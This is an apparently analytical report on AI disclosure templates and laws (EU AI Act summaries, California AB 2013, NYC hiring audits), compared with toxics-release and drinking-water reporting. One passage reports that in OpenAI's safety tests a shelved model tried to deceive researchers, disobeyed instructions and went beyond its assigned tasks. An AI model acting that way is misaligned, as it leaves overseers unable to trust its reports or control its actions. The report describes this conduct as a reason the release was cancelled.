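Earlier studies, as Tang and colleagues summarize them, found that practitioners in companies generally knew what good documentation should contain, but struggled with its scope, audience and level of detail, and got little support or reward for writing it. Tang and colleagues argue that generative AI adds a deeper problem, because developers often don't know what they can find out about a model. Seventeen volunteers are too few to show how common this is, and people who agreed to discuss documentation probably care about it more than most.

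In 2022, Hugging Face surveyed eight people in various jobs, only two of them machine learning engineers. The respondents found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest parts of a model card to write. In response, Hugging Face built a tool that suggests text for the bias and risk section, based on existing cards for similar models. It wanted to make cards easier to create and encourage authors to add more.

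Suggested text may well increase disclosure, but it could weaken the effect on mitigation. A developer might struggle with the section because nobody has tested the model, and suggested text lets them fill it in without running a test. Hugging Face could learn which effect is stronger by offering the text to a random half of developers and checking how many in each half run a new test.

### A canceled release and the attribution problem

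As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have shown that filling in a disclosure template led a developer to change a model, a dataset or a release. Templates may still have this effect, since nobody seems to have run a test that could detect it. Research on pollution reporting is much further along.

Individual cases in which a company documents its risks and also acts on them are difficult to use in place of such a study. OpenAI's decision not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra is a good example. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried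 to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI confirmed that the model it shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Withholding a model is a costly mitigation. But according to these accounts, researchers tested the model, compared the results with a release standard and found that the model failed, none of which requires a template. If OpenAI later published a card describing the tests, a reader would see a disclosed risk next to a serious response and might credit the card for that response, even though the decision came first.

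A template could have contributed indirectly, because a company that expects to publish its test results has an extra reason not to release a model that does badly on them. Showing this would require evidence from inside the company, such as a memo in which staff weigh how the results would look in public, or a comparison with similar models whose results the company never expected to publish. News reports about the decision contain neither, so the case is evidence that tests with a release standard can stop a launch, but not that a template influenced the decision.

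### A feasible study

A randomized trial could supply the missing evidence at a reasonable cost. It would need to separate the template from the testing that a good template demands, since the test alone might be enough to make developers act. Text classifiers would suit a first trial because they are cheap to retrain and outsiders can test them quickly. The trial could compare three groups:

| Group | What the team receives |
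|---|---|
| Short template | Questions about the model's purpose, its training and how to run it |
| Short template and test | The same questions, plus a free bias test with no need to write about the result |
| Full template and test | The same questions and test, plus fields for the result, what the team did about it and, if nothing, why |

It could run as follows:

1. Recruit 600 teams that are about to publish a toxicity classifier or similar model, and pay them all the same amount. Each team privately uploads its model before seeing a template.
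2. Run a hidden test on every model. Record how often it flags harmless comments containing identity terms and how many toxic comments it catches. Tell nobody the scores.
3. Assign 200 teams to each group at random.
4. Give every team four weeks to complete its template and publish.
5. Repeat the hidden test on the released models, and record which teams delayed, restricted or abandoned their release.
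6. Test the current versions again six months later, in case some teams fix their models after publication.

The main outcome would be the share of teams that cut their rate of wrongly flagged comments by a set amount, say 5 percentage points, without catching noticeably fewer toxic ones. Without the second condition, a team could succeed with a classifier that flags nothing. The researchers should decide before the trial begins how large the cut must be and how large a drop in toxic comments caught is acceptable.

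The analysis has to include teams that abandon a release and count abandonment as a separate outcome. Otherwise, if the full template led the teams with the worst models to give up, the remaining models would be better on average even though no team had improved its model.

With 200 teams per group, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of teams that mitigate. It could easily miss a smaller effect. Random assignment would also solve the parallel-trends problem, since the groups would differ only by chance at the start.

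Volunteers who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than other developers, and a small classifier is much easier to fix than a commercial language model. To study large developers, a platform or regulator could introduce a template for some kinds of model a year before others and compare how test results change in the two groups (difference-in-differences). It would have to start collecting test results at least a year beforehand to check for parallel trends, since companies may not keep old versions available to test later.

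Liang and colleagues published the 42 cards they wrote, so an easy first step would be to check whether the developers of those models later uploaded improved versions more often than the developers of the 92 control models. This could show whether receiving a detailed card prompted any developers to return to their model, but not what developers learn by writing a card themselves.

In the full trial, the most informative comparison would be between the two groups that receive the bias test. If the teams with the full template mitigate bias more often than the other group, having to report and explain the result increases mitigation. If both groups improve equally compared with the short template, the test caused the improvement, and a platform could get the same benefit by supplying the test without the extra fields.

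## How developers have responded to disclosure laws

Three laws that now require companies to publish information about AI systems can be compared with the voluntary templates and conference rules. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of a model's training data. California's AB 2013 requires similar documentation for generative AI systems, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools.

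Developers have published many more summaries under the EU law since regulators gained the power to fine them, but most are vague. There is still no good evidence that any of the three laws led a developer to change a model or its training data.

| | EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | California AB 2013 | New York City Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | July 2023 |
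| Who must publish | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools |
| What they publish | A fixed template about training data | Information on twelve topics, in any form | Results of a yearly independent bias audit, and a notice to applicants |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | No designated agency, though the state attorney general could sue | The city's consumer and worker protection department |
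| Cost of silence | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty in the law itself | Up to $1,500 per violation |

### What the EU template asks

In the AI Act, a "general-purpose AI model" is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must use the official template to publish the training-data summary by the time they release the model in the EU. Open-source developers must also comply.

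| Section | What the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The developer and model, the types of content (such as text or images), the amount of each within broad ranges, the languages, and the latest collection date |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The names of large datasets and a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Limited information about licensed data, and the names of other private datasets only if they are publicly known |
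| 2.3 Scraped data | The crawlers used (software that copies web pages), when they collected the data, the kinds of website, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Which of the developer's products supplied data, and what type |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A general description |
| 3. Data processing | Steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content |

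Small companies can list the top 5 percent of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. No developer has to list individual works or give the proportion of data from each source. These limits are a compromise between protecting trade secrets and protecting the rights of people whose work or personal data is in the training set, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

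Readers learn little from some of the fields, even when developers answer them correctly. Developers report the amount of text they used in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's much smaller SmolLM3 both fall in the top range. Developers also report whether they used each kind of source, but not how much, so a company that licensed one small dataset gives the same "yes" as one that licensed nearly everything.

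Section 3 of the template comes closest to covering mitigation, since removing illegal content from training data can stop a model from reproducing it. The rest of the template relies on readers to act. For example, the Commission hopes that companies building products on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse its training data is and then take steps against discrimination.

### The first five summaries

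Five months after the requirement took effect, few developers had complied. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched the web, model repositories and developers' legal pages for summaries, and by January 12, 2026, they had found five documents. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four were labeled as summaries under the Act, and the fifth was a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 with a similar structure.

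Blankvoort and colleagues graded each document on 242 points. They gave 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for an insufficient one, and gave more weight to more important points. Naming all the large public datasets had a weight of 20, while giving the date of the last update had a weight of 1. Bria AI's summary, for example, gave a date (weight 1) but no version number (weight 3), so it scored 1 out of 4, or 25 percent, for the completeness of its document details.

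| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Weakest part for transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) | General information, 75% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) | Scraped data, 84% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) | General information, 70% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) | Synthetic data, 60% |
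| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) | Scraped data and user data, both 0% |

Phi-4's summary scored 71 percent on the easier section, general information, but only 4 percent on public datasets. Asked about its use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question and could appear in any company's summary. The summary received a failing grade for its quality, but Microsoft had not yet missed a deadline. It released Phi-4 in December 2024, and developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

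The grades are a reasonable guide to which summaries are better, but small differences mean little. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than agreement between two independent scorers would have been. The overall figures also don't match the simple average of section scores that the paper describes. By that method, Bria would get 92.5 percent for transparency instead of 87, although the order of the five would stay the same.

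A more serious limitation is that some of the 242 points depend on whether an answer, such as the stated amount of training data, is accurate, which outsiders usually can't check. "Usefulness" means that a document is easy to obtain and understand. Blankvoort and colleagues did not test whether a copyright holder or anyone else could use it.

### What changed when fines became possible

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that many more developers had published summaries. The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has a later count.

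| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5, including the Phi-4 file |
| July | Maynard | 11 models covered |
| August 7 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 |
| December 2 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 |

By December, all six large developers whose summaries were missing in January had published at least one, as had Amazon, Nvidia, Adobe and Midjourney. In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries by December.

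Some of the increase comes from better searching. The lab found several summaries "accidentally", and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Developers also released many new models during the year, each of which may need a summary.

Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner comparison because Google made two disclosures about the same model. In late 2025, Google described the training data in a short passage of the model card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized the passage as a poor substitute for the template. By July 2026, Google had published a formal summary. Legal pressure is the most likely reason, since the obligation already applied and regulators were about to gain the power to impose fines. This is evidence that the law increased disclosure, but not that it changed what Google trained on, because the model's training data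 was already fixed.

Maynard suggests that the developers still missing in July were mostly waiting for the 2027 deadline for older models. That can't explain Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the examples given, which was too new to qualify. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue more convincingly, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that companies were taking advantage of the year between the start of the obligation and the start of enforcement.

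Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests covered the training-data summaries. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then be fined for failing to answer.

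Deciding whether a published summary is detailed enough is harder than pursuing a missing one. In early December, the lab described the AI Office's investigation of the summaries as ongoing, and its tracker listed no fines.

The number of summaries roughly doubled between August and December, but the share of models with one did not improve. In August, the lab had found 39 summaries and believed 20 were missing, so 66 percent had been published. In December, it had found 80 and believed 46 were missing, so 63 percent had been published. These figures are rough because one summary can cover several models and the list of missing ones is preliminary. The lab also said in August that it planned to require separate summaries for some related models, which would lower the December percentage.

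Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries and Anthropic for 6. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna trained on the same data, since models can share a summary when its content would be identical.

IBM earned every point for disclosing training inputs in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, yet the tracker lists four of its models as missing a summary and none as having one. IBM may have published much of the information elsewhere, so a missing summary is weak evidence that a company is secretive, although it may still be evidence of a violation.

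### The questions developers answered worst

The lab read nearly all of the 39 summaries available in August and found similar gaps in many of them. The worst gap was in the section on scraped data. The template asks for the most important domains, but the lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Some, including Mistral, didn't identify their crawlers either. Without a crawler's name, a publisher can't block it, which is one of the few direct actions a reader could take.

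Many developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version they had used. Each version covers a particular period, so a website owner who doesn't know which one a developer used can't look up whether it contained a given page.

Other developers used wording that didn't commit them to anything. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, so it's unclear whether it did so for the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in the section on illegal content. xAI may have removed it without saying so, but that section is one of the few places in the template where a developer can report a mitigation.

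The lab also found no mention of data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether Anthropic used the comments.

Of the 64 summaries graded by December, 46 had a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 had a D+ or lower for usefulness. Grades vary little within each company. All six OpenAI summaries received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and all three from Meta received a C and a D+. This could mean that companies reuse most of their text, but the grades are too coarse to prove it. However, the lab found important differences between the summaries that Anthropic and Mistral published for related models.

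Small and publicly funded developers still top the list. Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France all have summaries graded A or better in both categories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no summaries graded above C+ in either category.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026, to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve topics, but developers can choose how to present it. The table lists the topics with invented answers for a chatbot.

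| Topic | Vague answer | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | "Public websites and partners" | A list of datasets, websites and licensors |
| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | "It helps the model answer questions" | "We added court rulings to improve legal answers" |
| 3. Number of data points | "Trillions" | "12 to 15 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion of code" |
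| 4. Types of data points | "Text and images" | "Web pages, and photographs with English captions" |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | "It may be" | "Yes, including 60,000 novels from two publishers" |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed data | "Some of it" | "We licensed the novels but not the web pages" |
| 7. Whether it includes personal information | "It may" | "Yes, including names and locations in forum posts" |
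| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | "It may" | "Yes, average spending by age group from one retailer" |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | "We filter for quality" | "We deleted phone numbers to protect privacy" |
| 10. When the data was collected | "Collection is ongoing" | "March 2019 to June 2026, and continuing" |
| 11. When the developer first used each dataset | "During development" | "We first used the novels in May 2025" |
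| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | "Yes" | "Yes, 200 billion tokens from our previous model" |

Six of the topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer them with a "yes" that tells readers almost nothing. For example, the web pages used to train a large model will nearly always contain copyrighted text and personal information. "Datasheets for Datasets" had already described rewording its yes-or-no questions to avoid this problem.

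The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to the middle column. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes them as general statements that leave out details of particular datasets and closely follow the law's wording, "high-level summary". A vague answer may therefore comply with AB 2013, so it is difficult to blame the vagueness on weak enforcement alone.

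AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. The state attorney general could try to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, challenged the law in court. In *xAI v. Bonta*, filed in December 2025 against the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the company argued that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

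xAI has meanwhile published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice Think Fast, under a template that asks for more detail than AB 2013 about scraped websites. The lab gave them grades between C and C+. Since no developer's summary named the websites it had crawled as of August, publishing one evidently didn't require xAI to reveal much about its sources. If California accepts equally general answers, the trade-secret objection is less persuasive, but so is the claim that the law makes training data transparent.

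### Why a vague answer can be cheaper

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that can prevent data disclosure laws from achieving their aims. The specification gap is the difference between what a law requires developers to disclose and what it would have to require to meet its goals. The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring disclosure and getting accurate answers. The impact gap, which they also call the outcome gap, is the difference between complying with the law and changing how developers treat the people affected.

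Copyright illustrates the specification gap. A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained on a particular book, but the EU template and AB 2013 both ask for descriptions of datasets, which may not answer that question. Shen and colleagues distinguish these descriptions from access to the data itself. The least revealing kind of access would let someone submit a document and learn whether the data includes it. The EU's recommendation about answering requests comes close to this, but it is voluntary and covers whole web domains rather than individual documents.

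The novelist also can't settle the question by testing the finished model. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorize a text without reproducing it on request, so a failed attempt to extract the book doesn't show that the developer left it out. They suggest either requiring developers to disclose more or developing technical methods that can verify a claim without revealing the whole dataset.

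Enforcement is similarly limited because the AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but does not investigate whether particular works were in the training data. Copyright holders still have to prove in national courts that the developer used their work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Shen and colleagues expect that many false answers would come to light only if consumers, data workers or suppliers complained. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has now opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

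Answering honestly also exposes developers to legal risk, because naming a source of training data could help a copyright holder sue, perhaps in another country. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims about pirated books.

Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion knows that one of its datasets contains pirated books. The largest EU fine for an inadequate summary would be 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million. Naming the dataset would raise the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of each choice is:

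Honest answer: 0.10 × $1.5 billion = $150 million

Vague answer: chance of a fine × $600 million

The vague answer is cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine is above 25 percent. If the regulator usually imposed smaller fines, the chance of a fine would have to be higher for the vague answer to cost more. In California, penalties of a few thousand dollars per violation would add up to $150 million only if a court counted tens of thousands of violations.

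The calculation leaves out some risks of vague disclosure. The AI Office can fine a developer and also make it correct its disclosure, and evasion can damage the developer's reputation. But for most of the past year there was no chance of a fine, and the largest developers published almost nothing until just before fines became possible.

Based on the same numbers, disclosure could lead to mitigation. If the developer expected the regulator to insist on a real answer, its cheapest option might be to leave pirated books out of the training data for its next model. A developer that trains only on licensed or openly available data has much less to fear from answering honestly. This may be one reason Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data, got higher grades than most large companies.

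Nobody has yet shown that the EU template changed any developer's choice of data. The August 2027 deadline may provide some evidence, because developers will have to describe models they trained before the law applied. Researchers could then compare a company's older and newer models to see whether it stopped using disputed datasets or began removing more illegal content. The comparison would be rough, because developers can leave gaps for older models if they justify them, and companies may have changed their data because of lawsuits rather than the template.

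### Whether large developers could answer in full

When Euractiv asked in January 2026 why there were no summaries, Google and OpenAI replied that they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The researchers argued that a few small open-source teams had already published good summaries without being overwhelmed, so well-funded companies should be able to as well.

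The small developers show that the form is usable, but they often had simpler answers to give. Maynard notes that Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 all reported no user data, no commercial licensing and no crawling of their own. A truthful "no" earns a section full marks for transparency, and Apertus and Bria both scored 100 percent on six of the eight parts. A company that combines its own crawling with user conversations, private contracts and synthetic data has much more to document.

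The small developers also found parts of the template confusing. Hugging Face left out a field about synthetic data and put the information under the next heading. Blankvoort and colleagues themselves had trouble deciding what an ideal answer to each question would be, partly because the Commission had not explained why it chose some fields over others. They recommend a fuller guide to the template.

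Neither point excuses the most common gaps, though. A company knows the names of its own crawlers and should know which version of Common Crawl it downloaded, so providing these details would take very little work. Listing the scraped domains would take more, but crawling software normally records each page's address, and a program could count the pages or the amount of text from each domain. Reluctance is therefore a better explanation than difficulty for the gaps that matter most to copyright holders.

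### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 goes further than the other two laws because it requires a test. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and post a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the tool.

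In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators to search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

That doesn't mean 95 percent of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not use automated tools at all, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit can mean either that an employer is violating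 the law or that the law doesn't apply.

Missing disclosures are easier to identify under the EU template than under Local Law 144. Outsiders can see when a company releases a general-purpose model, so they can usually list the summaries that should exist, even if they disagree about how to count versions of the same model. Under Local Law 144, nobody outside the companies knows how many disclosures the law requires.

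The city could have investigated, but it did little. The New York State Comptroller found in a December 2025 audit that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. City helpline operators failed to route complaints about hiring tools correctly in 75 percent of the auditors' test calls. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

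Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated most groups similarly. Employers with worse results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them and posted nothing, or they could have fixed or abandoned a biased tool after seeing the audit, which is what the law's supporters wanted. The posted reports look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the city would need to collect every audit result confidentially, including those for tools that employers later dropped.

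## Whether reporting pollution reduced it

Researchers know much more about the effects of pollution reporting than about those of AI disclosure. Polluters have published pollution figures for named sites since the late 1980s, and public agencies separately measure some of the air and water nearby. Studies of drinking water, greenhouse gases and fracking all found that pollution or violations fell after a reporting rule. The evidence from the most famous program, the US Toxics Release Inventory, is weaker than its reputation suggests.

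### What factories have to report

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress wanted neighbors, consumers and environmental activists to have the emissions figures, according to The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012). The inventory doesn't cap emissions, so a factory that reports an enormous release has complied with this law, just as a developer who admits a serious fault has completed a model card.

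According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and makes, processes or otherwise uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical. The threshold for making or processing a chemical was 75,000 pounds in 1987, the first year listed in J. J. Keller's *§372.25 Thresholds for reporting* (2026). By 1989 it had fallen to 25,000 pounds, where it remains for most chemicals.

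The facility fills in a separate Form R for each chemical. It reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. It also reports on recycling and pollution prevention, and names someone the public can call with questions. Some facilities can instead file the simpler Form A, on which they certify that they don't have to give these details, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. The forms are due each July 1 for the previous calendar year, and EPA then publishes the data, according to its page *Reporting for TRI Facilities*.

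EPA released the first national figures in June 1989. *USA Today* ran a series on them after a three-month investigation, as the economist James Hamilton recounts in Nieman Reports. Managers could also learn something new from filling in the forms, because many companies had never added up their emissions before. In 1988, Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent. A developer might similarly notice a fault while writing a model card, although Monsanto also knew that the public was about to see its total.

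### How investors reacted

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) compared the stock returns of companies in the inventory with the returns predicted from ordinary market movements. On the day the figures came out, these companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value relative to that prediction. Newspaper and magazine journalists were more likely to write about a company's pollution if its figures were higher.

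For a company worth $2 billion, a loss of $4.1 million is only about 0.2 percent. The reaction shows that the pollution figures were new even to people who follow a company closely. It doesn't show that investors cared about pollution itself, since they may have expected lawsuits, cleanup costs or stricter rules.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the pollution data came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. People cite this study most often for the idea that disclosure works through investors.

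Comparing companies with their industry removes changes the whole industry shared, such as a recession or a cheaper solvent, but not the effect of a company's unusual year. Suppose a plant had a large spill in 1987. Its figure would shock investors in 1989, and its later figures would probably be lower even if the managers had done nothing. Investors may also have sold shares in companies they expected regulators to pursue, in which case regulators could have caused the later cuts.

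Investors can't be the whole explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of establishments responded when EPA expanded the list of chemicals. Establishments owned by private firms improved faster, even though those firms have no share price to protect. Smaller establishments and those close to their company's headquarters also improved faster. Large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones, as one might expect if they were managing total pounds.

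Investors seem able to change what a company does by pressuring it directly. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2021), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, found that companies targeted by shareholders' environmental campaigns reduced toxic releases and spent more on pollution control. Air quality also improved within a mile of the targeted plants, so the companies were not just adjusting their reports. But the campaigners chose their targets and may have picked some companies that were ready to change. A shareholder campaign also puts much more pressure on a company than a published number does.

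### Why reported releases may have fallen faster than pollution

According to EPA, reported releases fell by about 43 percent over the first eleven years. There are several reasons to doubt that disclosure caused this fall, although its supporters have often assumed it did.

Nobody had collected these figures before the inventory, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. If releases had been falling by 5 percent a year since 1980, they would have dropped by about 43 percent in eleven years without any new law. There was also no group of exempt factories with comparable data, so researchers can't use a simple difference-in-differences comparison for the program's start.

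EPA has added chemicals to the reporting list and removed others, and in the late 1990s it began requiring reports from more industries, such as power plants. Total reported pollution can therefore rise or fall even when no factory has changed anything. Analysts usually track only the chemicals that were on the list throughout. That makes the years comparable, but a factory that replaces a listed solvent with an unlisted one will appear to have eliminated that pollution.

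The thresholds create a less obvious problem because they depend on how much of a chemical a factory handles, not how much it releases. The table shows a hypothetical factory that processes slightly less of a chemical in its second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds processed (threshold: 25,000) | 26,000 | 24,000 | −8% |
| Pounds released | 5,000 | 4,600 | −8% |
| Pounds reported as released | 5,000 | No report | Apparently −100% |

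Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this error using data from Massachusetts. Up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline may be an illusion created by factories that dropped below a threshold and stopped reporting. Bennear also found that when analysts rank facilities from cleanest to dirtiest and divide them into quarters, they may put a facility in the wrong quarter up to 45 percent of the time. Neighbors, journalists and rival companies would use these rankings, so the error matters even to someone who doesn't care about the national trend.

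Factories also estimate most of their figures. ProPublica reports that few measure what comes out of their smokestacks and that the EPA doesn't require them to. Many instead use standard formulas for the average release from a given process, and some of these formulas are decades old.

de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. The large drops that plants reported did not always appear in the air. They then tested the numbers with Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30 percent of the numbers in many natural datasets begin with 1 and only about 5 percent begin with 9. People who make up figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed it, but the factories' reports did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for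 these two heavily regulated chemicals.

The two researchers also found that plants reporting the same figure year after year were probably understating their emissions. Researchers could apply the same test to AI disclosures by looking for limitations sections that a developer copies from one model to the next. Oversight may make reports more accurate. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues found that lead reports became more accurate after EPA changed its rules on lead in 2001 (*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, 2014).

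Other errors overstate pollution. Boeing's factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. The figure rose because Boeing had begun counting the chromium materials it bought without subtracting what stayed on its aircraft or in its filters. EPA noticed the figures and asked about them, but the factory replied that they were correct. Boeing corrected them only after ProPublica's reporters, who at first thought they had found an environmental disaster, worked out the mistake from state records.

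ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities whose reports implied the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29 percent said they had made errors. That rate can't be applied to the whole inventory, since facilities that had overstated their releases were more likely to end up in the group. But the errors show that a precise number on an official form can be badly wrong for years without anyone checking it. When EPA does fine companies over the inventory, it is almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting the wrong amount.

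Even where pollution actually fell, the inventory may not have been the cause. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui linked oil refineries' reports to census data on the same plants and found that the decline in their toxic releases was largely a byproduct of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet a legal limit on one pollutant often captures others too.

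The best evidence that the inventory reduced pollution comes from comparing places. Hamilton found that plants cut airborne carcinogens more where voter turnout, his measure of residents' political power, was higher. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) found that, among 25,523 plants, those with more newspapers nearby received more press coverage of their emissions and released less. Both results suggest that local pressure led plants to pollute less. However, places with active voters and several newspapers may also have stricter local officials, who could have reduced pollution without the inventory.

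It is less clear how many residents use the data directly. Sanders found that additional inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution, contrary to earlier research, which found that the information did not change what households did.

### Water reports in the mail

A 1996 law gave researchers a better comparison by requiring US water utilities to send customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every customer, while states could let smaller ones publish it in a newspaper instead or, if very small, just make it available.

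Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at utilities that had to mail reports with the change at smaller utilities that did not. The mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

This study avoids the inventory's biggest problem because violations were on record from well before the rule. Its main weakness is that large and small utilities differ in many ways besides how they deliver a report. Other drinking-water rules also changed in the 1990s, and large utilities may have had the money and engineers to respond sooner. Small utilities had to disclose too, so the result concerns mailing the report to people rather than disclosure in general.

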